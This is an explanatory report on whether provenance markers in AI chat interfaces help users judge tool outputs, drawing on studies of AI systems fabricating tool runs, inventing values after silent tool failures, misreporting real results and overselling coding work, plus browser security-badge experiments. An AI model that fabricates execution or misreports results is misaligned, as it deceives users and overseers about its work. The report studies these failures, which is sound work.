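# Can interface provenance markers calibrate user trust in AI tool outputs?

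## What a provenance marker is and what calibrated trust means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can run programs, search the web and query databases through connected software, and they use the results in their answers. Many of their interfaces show when this happens, for example with a line of text during a web search, a button that lists sources or a panel that opens to show code. These are provenance markers, interface elements that indicate where part of an answer came from and, in this report, specifically that a tool actually ran. The hope is that users will trust results that software computed and doubt those that a model made up. Whether they do depends on human attention and habit as much as on engineering.

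Markers are needed because a model can write that it used a tool when it did not. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes its tests of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in those tests, yet it repeatedly wrote that it had run code. In one conversation it wrote that it had done the work on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. This is fabricated execution, in which an answer reports a tool's result although the tool never ran.

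The mention of a laptop reveals that this particular answer is false. Without it, the answer would be an ordinary sentence such as "I ran the script and the average is 4.7", and a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether a script ran. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the released version of o3 had Python and web browsing, so the same sentence could be false in Transluce's tests and true in the released version. Extra detail doesn't help either, because a model can supply a plausible script, a running time and six decimal places for a computation that never took place.

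Later models have the problem too. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe "overselling", a wider category that includes fabricated work, in 1.8% of 4,788 real, public sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Transluce defined overselling as prose that would give a false picture to a user who read nothing else, when the accurate picture was available in the tool outputs, the logs or the model's own reasoning. So there is often a record of what happened separate from the assistant's prose, and a marker shows the user a little of it.

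### How a tool call works

The record exists because models do not operate tools themselves. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers. What the model produces is a tool call, a structured request that outside software run a program, search or query. The software around the model that carries out these requests and returns their results is the runtime. OpenAI illustrates the sequence for developers with a question about the weather in Paris, which goes roughly like this:

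1. The application sends the model the user's question, together with a description of each available tool and the form of input it accepts.
2. The model writes a tool call. In Anthropic's format, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the call contains the name of the tool, the input for it and a unique identifier.
3. The runtime executes the call, either on the developer's own machines or on the AI company's servers.
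4. The runtime returns the result to the model. The identifier ties the result to the call that produced it, and if the tool failed, the runtime can flag an error instead.
5. The model writes the answer: "The weather in Paris today is 25C."

In longer tasks the model may go back to step 2 several times before it answers.

The model alone wrote the sentence about Paris. The runtime supplied a temperature, but nothing in the sequence forces the model to copy it correctly, and a model that skipped steps 2 to 4 could write the same sentence. A model can also misstate the result of a real call. In one session that Transluce examined, an agent made sixteen calls to a tool for asking the user questions, but the tool was broken and returned an empty reply each time. The agent then listed decisions the user had supposedly made, and the confused user asked where the answers had come from. This is a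 misreported result rather than fabricated execution, because the tool did run but the agent's answer didn't match what it returned.

Control over the screen is divided in the same way. The model writes the answer and controls much of its appearance, since it can produce headings, tables and code blocks. The runtime records which tool calls ran and what they returned. The application draws everything around the answer, including any marker. Developers receive the call records separately from the model's text. With Anthropic's code execution tool, the commands and their results come as distinct blocks, followed by Claude's text. OpenAI's web search returns one item for the search and another for the message. The search item has its own identifier and shows whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for something within a page. The message item contains the text and its citations.

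An application that draws its marker from the runtime's record therefore gives the user evidence that the model's prose cannot. When the application fills a panel with Python from that record, the user can tell that the code ran, whereas the model could have written the same code in its answer without running it. This evidence is limited, because the model still chose what code to run, the run may have ended in an error, and the figure in the answer may differ from the one in the output.

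### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini display

The data would let a company mark every tool call and every answer without one. The companies' own help pages describe something much patchier.

OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for "some" data-analysis tasks. OpenAI advises users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, but names no button or panel for doing so. If the answer depends on a particular method, OpenAI advises asking ChatGPT to show it. The user then has to rely on the model's own account of what it did, which is the kind of evidence that failed in the o3 case. The companion page, *Extracting insights with ChatGPT data analysis*, describes tables, charts and file previews at length. Its examples include a table of weekly sales totals and a table of the planets' distances from the Sun, which ChatGPT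 produces without an uploaded file. OpenAI mentions no sign that would tell a user which of these tables involved running code.

ChatGPT seems to show users when it has run code, at least some of the time. A 2026 guide from Coursera, the online-course company, describes a "View analysis" button at the end of a response that opens the code ChatGPT wrote and ran. But some runs may not get a button. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, written when o3 came out, lists Python use "both visible and invisible" among the model's tools in ChatGPT. The reasons given for invisible use, which included speed and not breaking the answer's formatting, came from the model itself, so they deserve some caution, and the product may have changed since. If the description is right, though, ChatGPT can run a calculation without showing any sign of it on the screen.

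Searches are easier to see. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, responses that use web search "may include citations", and a Sources button, "when available", opens a list of cited sources and other relevant links. OpenAI does not explain what a missing button means. In August 2026, the button moved for some users from the foot of the response into a three-dot menu, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026), whose writer expected very few people to click there.

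Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* describes an indicator that appears while Claude is searching, followed by a response with citations and source links. For code, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes "user-friendly summaries of its actions" and the ability to review and audit what Claude did in its sandbox, the isolated computer where the code runs. Anthropic lists these two features among its protections against attacks that trick Claude into leaking data. Users can presumably also use them to check whether a calculation took place, but Anthropic does not present them that way. Anthropic's wording suggests that Claude writes the summaries, which would make them model-written prose, like the answer itself, even if the interface displays them separately. Neither page describes what the user sees when Claude runs no code or makes no search.

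Google comes closest to explaining an absent marker. In Gemini, a Sources button may appear below or within a response, and Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that if users cannot find one, Gemini provided no links for that response. This leaves open whether Gemini searched. The button also doesn't mean that a listed page supports the answer, since Google describes the links as content "related to" parts of it, which can include the user's own files and emails. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* explains how to make and edit charts from a spreadsheet but mentions no way to see code. In Google Sheets, however, users can open "Analysis steps" to check how Gemini arrived at a result.

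None of these help pages describes a notice that no tool ran. The user has to infer it from a missing marker, which can have several causes: the model called no tool, the call was invisible, the response came without links, or the button has moved into a menu. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant runs code for 60 of every 100 arithmetic questions and displays a marker for 45 of those 60. A marker then always means that code ran, but 15 of the 55 unmarked answers (27%) also rest on a real computation. A user who treated every unmarked answer as made up would be wrong about those 15, and would probably soon stop doing it.

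### Trust, reliance and discernment

A marker should be judged by its effect on reliance, meaning what people do with an output, because reliance has consequences. "More trust" is a poor measure because trust is an attitude. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one, for instance by redoing by hand a sum that the assistant really did compute. A marker that made people suspicious of every output would prevent over-reliance but make the assistant useless.

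Discernment takes both errors into account. If *A*(correct) is the share of correct outputs that people accept and *A*(incorrect) the share of incorrect outputs that they accept, then

discernment = *A*(correct) − *A*(incorrect).

Discernment is 1 for a person who accepts every correct output and no incorrect ones, and 0 for a person who accepts both kinds equally often, whether always, never or at random. The rate of over-reliance is *A*(incorrect) and the rate of under-reliance is 1 − *A*(correct), so discernment also equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Statisticians call the same quantity Youden's J and use it to judge medical tests. When an experiment collects trust ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is the average rating of correct outputs minus the average rating of incorrect ones.

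In a hypothetical example, users who see no badge accept 80% of an assistant's correct answers and 60% of its fabricated ones. The company then adds a badge reading "verified with tools" to any answer in which some tool ran, even if that tool didn't produce the figure the answer gives. An answer can therefore get the badge for a real web search and still contain a fabricated calculation. Acceptance rises to 90% for correct answers and 70% for fabricated ones. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the interface attaches the badge only to results a tool returned, and users have learned to be wary when it is missing.

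| | Correct answers accepted | Fabricated answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Badge on any answer where some tool ran | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Badge only on results a tool returned | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

The "verified with tools" badge raised users' trust but did not change how well they could tell good answers from fabricated ones. They rejected good answers ten points less often and accepted fabricated ones ten points more often.

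A company could easily mistake this for a success. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 answers are correct and 50 are fabricated. Before the badge, users accept 760 correct answers and reject 20 fabricated ones, for 780 good decisions. With the badge, they accept 855 and reject 15, for 870 good decisions, but they also accept 35 fabricated answers, up from 30. The number of good decisions rises only because the badge makes users accept more answers and most answers are correct. A banner reading "this assistant is usually right" might have had the same effect.

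Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the output is. One way to test for it is to ask people how likely each answer is to be right. About 80% of the answers they give an 80% chance should be right. A person can be calibrated without having any discernment. Someone who knows that an assistant is right 95% of the time, and so gives every answer a 95% chance, is perfectly calibrated but will also accept every fabrication.

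A marker could also help users calibrate their trust in individual answers. Suppose 86 of every 100 answers have a marker and 99% of those are right, while only 70% of the other 14 are. The assistant is still right about 95% of the time, but a user who takes the marker into account knows which 14 answers to check.

### What a marker has to do

A long way separates a record in the runtime from a better decision by a user, and losses along the way multiply. If 70% of users notice that a marker is missing, 70% of those understand what its absence means, and 70% of those act on it, then only about a third of all users do anything differently. For a marker to improve discernment, it has to meet all of these conditions:

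1. It is informative, which means that it appears more often on correct results than on fabricated ones. A badge on every answer fails here, however carefully people look at it.
2. People notice it, and also notice when it is missing. The missing marker is the harder case, because a fabricated execution puts nothing on the screen to catch the eye.
3. People understand what it covers. "Ran code" means that some program ran. It does not mean that the program was the right one, or that the answer reports its output faithfully.
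4. It is durable under repetition, so that a user who has seen it on a thousand good answers still registers its absence on the next one.
5. It is hard to forge, both for the model, which can write text that looks like a marker, and for outsiders whose web pages and documents end up in the conversation.
6. People act on it. A user who sees that no code ran and pastes the figure into a budget anyway is no better off than one who never looked.

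## How AI systems invent tool results, and which inventions a marker can expose

Suppose a user asks for last quarter's sales, which were $421,000, and the assistant replies, "I queried the database, and the total is $412,000." At least four failures could have produced that reply. In most of them, the user would still see a provenance marker, even if the application generates the marker from the runtime's record of tool calls.

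| What went wrong | Does a "tool ran" marker appear? |
|---|---|
| The model never queried the database and made up the figure. | No |
| The query failed or returned something unusable, and the model made up a figure. | Usually |
| The query returned $421,000, and the model misreported it. | Yes |
| The query covered the wrong quarter, and the model reported its result accurately. | Yes |

A missing marker can expose fabricated execution, the failure in the top row. In the other rows a tool ran, so the marker is accurate even though the figure is wrong. How much a marker can help depends on how often models fail in each way.

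### When no tool runs

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models connected to simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which a model reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in 38.5% of runs. During these runs, the runtime changed one input of the model's first tool call. This should have little effect on these rates, because a run without a tool call has no input to change.

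The true rates are probably higher. Gurram counted cases with a fixed rule that rarely flagged an answer wrongly but missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged. By the judge's count, Gemini 2.0 Flash invented results in 65.5% of runs.

Most of these inventions had a mundane cause. The models did not use the structured tool calls that commercial products rely on. They wrote their requests as ordinary text, which the runtime then had to interpret. A run went wrong like this:

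1. The model writes a line labeled "Action" that names a tool and its input, for example the weather tool and the city of Mumbai.
2. The runtime should now stop the model, run the tool and hand back the result. But Gurram's runtime had no stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the model pause, so the model keeps writing.
3. The model writes a "Final Answer" containing the temperature it expects the tool to return.
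4. The parser, the part of the runtime that interprets the model's text, gives priority to a final answer. It finds one and ends the run.
5. The action never runs, and the user receives a temperature that no tool produced.

Commercial models called no tool in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and a final answer together. These rates describe models in one particular runtime. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% with another runtime that let it use structured calls. Gurram expects that a stop sequence, or a rule rejecting answers that follow an unexecuted action, would remove much of the problem.

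The simulated tools don't seem to explain the result. In a smaller test with different tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Because of this mechanism, an application's marker has to be based on whether the tool ran. The model did write a request to use the weather tool, so an application that looked for requests in the model's text would display a marker for a tool that never ran.

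If it does, a missing marker can be strong evidence, though its strength varies by model. The table gives some of Gurram's counts of runs without a tool call, and how many of those runs reported an invented result according to the AI judge's provisional labels.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Of those, runs with an invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 190 | 131 (69%) |
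| Hermes 3 (8B) | 200 | 126 | 97 (77%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 200 | 120 | 29 (24%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 24 (86%) |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | – |

GPT-4.1 mini usually called a tool, but when it didn't, it almost always made something up. GPT-4o mini skipped the tool far more often, but usually invented nothing when it did. Gurram did not count refusals, blanks, statements of intent or unfilled placeholders as inventions, and a user would notice most of those without a marker.

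A model can also invent a figure without mentioning a tool. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps engineers choose settings for metal 3D printing and relies on a separate prediction model for its numbers. In a baseline test in which the agent called no tools, 80.4% of runs contained a fake tool call written as text, and 17.5% also contained a fake result. One answer gave a "spatter index of 1.41" with a 90% confidence interval. Under a more neutral prompt, the fake calls disappeared, but the agent still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings in response to 90% of the 505 requests for the prediction model's output. Only 5% of the answers presented them as coming from a model or database.

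A missing marker is just as useful for the other answers, since the engineer needs to know that no prediction model ran, whether or not the agent claims that one did. When the agent writes "I ran the model" with no marker beside it, the engineer can see the contradiction. But an unmarked number without that claim looks like any other sentence, so the engineer has to realize that the question called for a prediction model.

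*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often more recent models skip tool calls. The benchmark has 750 finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate tasks that require a tool. In each task, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model has probably memorized, so the answer shows whether the model used the tool's result. The 19 models in the main ranking skipped the tool in 11.8% to 28.5% of these tasks.

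A model that skips a tool call may answer from memory without claiming to have looked anything up, which is not a fabricated execution, but some models do claim a lookup. Two small open models that Soni left out of the ranking ran no tools on these tasks, perhaps partly because of a parser problem in one case. Several of their answers still credited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

### When the tool fails

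In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model writes when a tool fails, such as when a database times out or a download comes back empty. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems that a model could answer only by using a tool, such as what the balance of a particular bank account is. The runtime forced the model to call the tool and returned something unusable every time, even on retries. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

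The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or if it declined to answer and blamed a made-up policy or limitation. On the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, though the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. Nearly all of the dishonest responses gave an unsupported value.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest responses |
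|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues classed none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses as dishonest when the tool reported an error, but many when the tool reported success and returned nothing usable. Some of those responses repeated garbled output that users would recognize as wrong, such as a balance of "#Zx!!", while others contained an ordinary-looking figure.

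With this model, an application that hid its marker whenever a tool reported an error would remove it only from answers that were already honest. When a tool wrongly reports success, the application receives the same misleading status as the model and displays the marker next to an invented value.

Models may invent results after silent failures even more often in other settings. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models empty or malformed results from tools that reported success, and the models treated those results as real data in 56.6% of valid responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on the comparable failures in Sethi and colleagues' tests, averaging about 13% under a neutral prompt. The two experiments used different tools and definitions, so the gap may have little to do with the models themselves.

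An agent can also hide a failed action behind a successful one. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that fails to download a file and, instead of reporting the failure, invents the file's contents and saves them to the user's computer. An interface that marks successful tool use would correctly show that the agent created a file, and the user could open it and find data. This marker would be worse than none, because its accurate record of tool use would make the invented contents more believable.

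*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects several bug reports from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In one, the model invented tool output after the user or the system had cancelled part of a batch of simultaneous tool calls. If an interface displayed a single marker for the whole batch, the calls that ran would make the invented output look more credible.

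Sethi and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt:

- Adding an instruction to verify the tool's output, while keeping the instruction to rely on it, cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 6.5%.
- Replacing the instruction to rely on the output with one to verify it cut them to 4.5%.
- Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut them to 0.9%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

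They argue that all three changes instruct the model to check the output, but only the status line gives it something acceptable to write when the check fails. The other two prompts still call for an answer. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined specified what a model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the prompts of three of those frameworks cut dishonesty by half to four-fifths.

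This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate it. The instruction for the status line also lists things that count as failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. That list closely matches the failures in the benchmark, so it may account for some of the improvement. Every tool call in the benchmark fails, so the results can't show how often the status line would lead a model to write "FAILED" when the tool had worked.

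An application could still use the line. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its response was an honest report more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it invented something in nearly half its responses. The line is weaker evidence than the runtime's record because the model writes it, but it covers failures that the record lists as successes.

### When the tool works and the answer is still wrong

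Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) studied answers that go wrong after a tool has returned good data. They gave four fairly small open models conversations in which the tool had already run and asked them to write the final answer. AI judges compared 9,163 answers with the tool's output. *ToolHACE* reports that 2,155 of them, a little under a quarter, were faulty.

Only 14.2% of the faulty answers contradicted a value the tool had returned. The most common fault, at 32.7%, was leaving out something the user had asked for. Another 29.8% added unsupported details. The remaining 23.3% went into a category meant for claims that no tool could support, such as an offer to book a table when the assistant has no booking tool. So the swapped digits in the sales example are probably not typical.

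These faults are hard to find even with the tool's output at hand. Ivanov and colleagues asked AI models to pick out the exact words that were wrong, and scored them from 0 to 100, penalizing both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4o scored about 66 overall and 51 on contradicted values. A small model trained for the task scored about 79 overall and 72 on contradicted values. A user who sees only "ran code" has much less information than either model had.

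Soni's benchmark separates skipped tool calls from errors after a call, which makes it possible to estimate how useful a marker would be for different models. The last column of the table, calculated from Soni's figures, gives the share of answers that used the result faithfully, among those with a tool call.

| Model | Tool skipped | Tool called, but result ignored or details invented | Faithful answers among those with a tool call |
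|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.9% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 5.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 6.7% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 13.2% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 32.0% | 60% |

The results are fairly encouraging for markers. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models, so most failures would leave no marker on the screen. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a missing marker would have flagged about three-quarters of failures. But a marker on an answer from Llama 3.1 8B would be a much weaker sign that the answer reflects the tool's result, because the model ignored or embellished the result in two in five answers with a tool call. Models also ignored results far more often in finance than in cybersecurity, perhaps because a share price learned in training competes with the one the tool returns.

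Soni included 250 questions that needed no tool. Llama 3.1 70B called one anyway for 78% of them, and the smaller Llama model did so for 98%, so a marker on the smaller model's answers would tell the user very little.

The last failure in the opening table is a tool that runs correctly on the wrong input. To create this failure, Gurram had the runtime change the first tool call in a run after the model wrote it, replacing one input with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days away. Gurram compared each altered run with an ordinary run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where the altered call executed and no call was rejected as invalid, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice that the result was for the wrong city and repeat the call.

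Because the runtime inserted these errors, the experiment doesn't measure how often models choose a wrong input themselves. It does suggest that such mistakes usually reach the final answer and are hard to notice there. Gurram also had three AI models judge the answers against a short description of each task, without access to the correct tool result. By majority vote, they found that the altered input raised the error rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 22 under the full check. A user reading an answer about the weather in London is in a similar position. The "tool ran" marker is accurate and the answer may match the tool's output exactly, so the user could catch the error only by looking at the input.

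### How current models compare

Many of the highest rates come from old or small models, and newer ones seem to do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test with prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. According to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and fake results, while Mythos Preview wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

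AI models have also become more honest about their programming work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, which reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

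Neither of these measures isolates invented tool results. Dishonest summaries can misdescribe tools that did run, and misaligned behavior is a much wider category. The Mythos Preview test is closer, but its prompts are designed to elicit invention, so its failure rate of about 15% doesn't show how often invention happens in everyday use. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions, which is probably a better indication of scale, though it too covers more than fabricated execution.

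### The most a marker could tell a user

A hypothetical example shows what a marker could achieve with an ideal user. An assistant answers 1,000 questions that each need a tool. For 900 of them it runs the tool and reports the result correctly, and for 40 it runs the tool but misreports the result. For the other 60 it never runs the tool, though 10 of those answers happen to be right. The application marks every answer for which a tool ran, and no others.

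| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 900 | 40 | 4.3% |
| No marker | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| All answers | 910 | 90 | 9.0% |

An unmarked answer here is about twenty times as likely to be wrong as a marked one. A user who accepts every marked answer and rejects every unmarked one avoids 50 of the 90 errors but also rejects 10 correct answers. That user accepts 98.9% of correct answers and 44.4% of wrong ones, a discernment of about 54 points. Nobody can do better using only the presence or absence of the marker, because the other 40 errors carry the same marker as the 900 correct answers.

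Real conversations also include questions that don't need a tool. Suppose the user adds 1,000 of these, such as who wrote a particular novel, and the assistant answers 950 correctly without running a tool. Of the 1,060 answers that are now unmarked, only 100 (9.4%) are wrong, so a user who rejected them all would also reject 960 correct answers. A missing marker is useful only if the user can recognize which answers should have had one.

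The marker's value also changes as models and runtimes improve. Fixes like the ones Gurram proposes would reduce skipped calls but not misreported results. Suppose a newer assistant skips the tool for only 6 of the original 1,000 questions and gets one right by luck, but still misreports 40 results. It makes 45 errors, half as many as before, and a missing marker exposes just 5 of them.

With this better assistant, the marker could leave users worse off. Suppose users without a marker catch a third of all errors because some figures look odd. With the marker, they reject every unmarked answer but stop checking the marked ones. The marker then raises the number of errors they catch from 30 to 50 with the older assistant, but lowers it from 15 to 5 with the newer one.

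## Whether people notice a security badge, or notice that it is missing

These calculations assume that users can tell which answers have a marker. To catch a false claim that the AI ran code, a user has to know that the interface shows lines such as "ran code", expect one on this answer, and notice that it is missing while reading something else.

People who bank and shop online have had the same problem for two decades. A criminal could copy a bank's logo, layout and login form, but for years most fake sites lacked the padlock that browsers display when a connection is encrypted. Users learned to "look for the lock" before typing a password. Researchers have tested whether people notice when such security signs disappear, first in small laboratory studies and later with millions of browsers.

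### Removing the clues one by one

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) studied 67 customers of one bank, most of them students and none with a technical degree or job. As an extra safeguard, the bank had each customer choose a picture, called a site-authentication image, which it displayed above the password box at every login. The bank repeatedly told customers not to log in if their picture was missing.

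Each participant sat alone at a laptop and ran five errands on the bank's website, such as looking up an account balance. The first errand needed no login and the second involved a normal one. Software on the laptop then altered what the participants saw, although their real connection to the bank stayed encrypted:

1. In the third errand, the padlock and the letters "https" in the address disappeared.
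2. In the fourth, they were still missing, and a notice replaced the customer's picture. It said that the bank was upgrading the feature, and it misspelled "maintenance".
3. In the fifth, a full-page warning from Internet Explorer 7 appeared instead of the password page. It advised people to close the site, but they could click to continue.

Twenty-eight participants used their own bank accounts, 19 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 played the same doctor with an added paragraph about wanting to keep the password safe. The table gives the number who entered a password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose behavior they could not confirm.

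| What changed | Own account | Role-playing | Role-playing, told to value security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 27 of 27 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 63 of 63 |
| Picture replaced by a notice | 23 of 25 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 30 of 57 |

No participant withheld a password when the padlock and "https" disappeared, and none mentioned the change when asked about difficulties with the task. The sample is small, but the result makes a large effect unlikely. If one in ten customers would have stopped, the chance of 27 in a row carrying on would be only about 6%. Three participants mentioned the missing indicators later, when explaining how they had reacted to another clue, so ignorance of the indicators doesn't fully explain the result.

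Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords even though the picture was missing. Its absence should have been much easier to notice, since the customers had chosen the picture themselves, it normally appeared right above the password box, and the bank had told them what it meant if the picture wasn't there. The two who stopped both gave the missing picture as their reason.

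The notice gave people an innocent explanation for the missing picture, so the result doesn't measure only whether they noticed. Some of the 23 may have seen that the picture was gone and believed the bank was upgrading it. A real attacker could use the same trick, so the result is still a fair measure of how well the picture protected customers.

The warning page stopped far more people, including 14 of the 22 who were using their own accounts. Two of those 14 had already stopped at the previous step. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people more suspicious by the time the warning appeared. At least one participant trusted a reassuring badge over the explicit warning, ignoring the warning and then entering the password "on seeing the proper" picture.

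Schechter and colleagues also found that people took more care when the risk was their own. At the warning page, 63% of all role-players entered the password, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. Across the three clues, the own-account group behaved significantly more securely than the role-players as a whole, but its difference from the plain role-playing group alone was not significant. The added paragraph about security made no measurable difference. Experiments in which people judge made-up AI answers for a fixed fee may therefore underestimate how careful those people would be with their own money, although having their own money at risk did not help anyone notice the missing padlock.

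### A badge with the company's name on it

Browser makers and certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, tried a more informative sign. A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate, a digital file issued by one of these authorities. An ordinary certificate confirms only that its holder controls a web address. For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the authority also checks that a legally registered organization is behind the site. EV certificates arrived in 2007, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome*, and cost more because people have to do some of the checking.

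Browsers showed a badge beside the web address of sites that passed the extra checks, usually the organization's legal name and often in green. One purpose was to fight phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. A criminal could copy everything on PayPal's page but was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in the name of PayPal, Inc., so a careful user would see that the name was missing from the address bar and leave.

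In January 2019 Google tested whether hiding the badge changed users' behavior. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes the two-week experiment. Chrome hid the badge from a random 1% of people using its standard release (the stable channel), while another 1% kept it for comparison. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser, and people were using them normally on real websites. The table covers their behavior on pages with EV certificates.

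| Behavior | Badge shown | Badge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, as a share of page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, as a share of times Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, as a share of page visits | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Site-information box opened, as a share of page visits | 0.25% | 0.02% |

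Only the last difference is statistically significant. Form submissions matter most here because they are how people hand over passwords and card numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.30 percentage points fewer submissions without the badge to 0.37 points more. So even at the lower end of that range, hiding the badge prevented less than 1% of submissions. The estimate for downloads is much less precise, and the data are compatible with a fall of a quarter.

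The site-information box opens when a user clicks the padlock or the badge. People who could see the badge opened the box more than ten times as often as those who couldn't, but they rarely did anything in it, and the number of useful actions per page visit barely changed. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the large badge either attracted accidental clicks or made people curious. If people were curious, then some users noticed the badge, even though they didn't notice when it was missing.

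The researchers found one other exception when they looked separately at the 20 most-visited sites with EV certificates, which they did not name. On one site, users who couldn't see the badge averaged 14.3 visits, compared with 18.6 for those who could, a difference too large for the number of comparisons to explain. Visits also appeared to fall on four other sites, but this could be chance. The researchers did not adjust these counts for how much each person browsed overall, so one group may just have browsed more. But the first site's customers may also have learned to expect the badge, and a 23% fall in visits would matter to its owner.

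Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure everything. Some users might have reacted in ways Chrome didn't record, such as typing a throwaway password. Most of the measures were totals across all EV sites, which could hide reactions on particular ones. The experiment also resembled a nearly perfect forgery, in which everything except the badge looks right. On a less convincing fake, a missing badge might prompt someone to look more closely at a strange address.

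The sites were also genuine. Most people had presumably reached them in the usual way and seen the usual address, so carrying on was the right decision. The experiment is very strong evidence that a missing badge rarely makes people cautious when nothing else looks wrong, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a site that already seemed suspicious.

A survey by the same team suggests that people also overlook cues that are present. The researchers showed 1,180 Americans a screenshot of a Google login page whose address ended in "tinyurl.com" and asked which website it was. 85% answered Google, while 13% correctly identified the site from its address. None of six address bar redesigns meant to emphasize the real domain made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. The participants had nothing at stake, but the researchers had directly asked them to identify the site,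 a prompt people don't get in ordinary browsing.

Google acted on these results within months. On August 8, 2019, O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that the badge would move into the box that opens when a user clicks the padlock. The change came with Chrome 77, released on September 10 (Sophos News, 2019). Firefox planned the same move for October, and Safari had dropped the company name a year earlier, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Chrome's developers based their case on more than one experiment. In an explanation published by Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, they concede that no single study proves the badge completely ineffective or impossible to fix.

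### Seeing a badge and using it

If hiding a badge has no effect, people may never have seen it, or they may have seen it and not cared. Unlike browser statistics, eye tracking can distinguish between these explanations. In *Exploring User Reactions to Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008) tracked the gaze of 28 people as they looked up prices in seven mock online shops. After each shop, participants rated how willing they would be to pay there with their own credit card.

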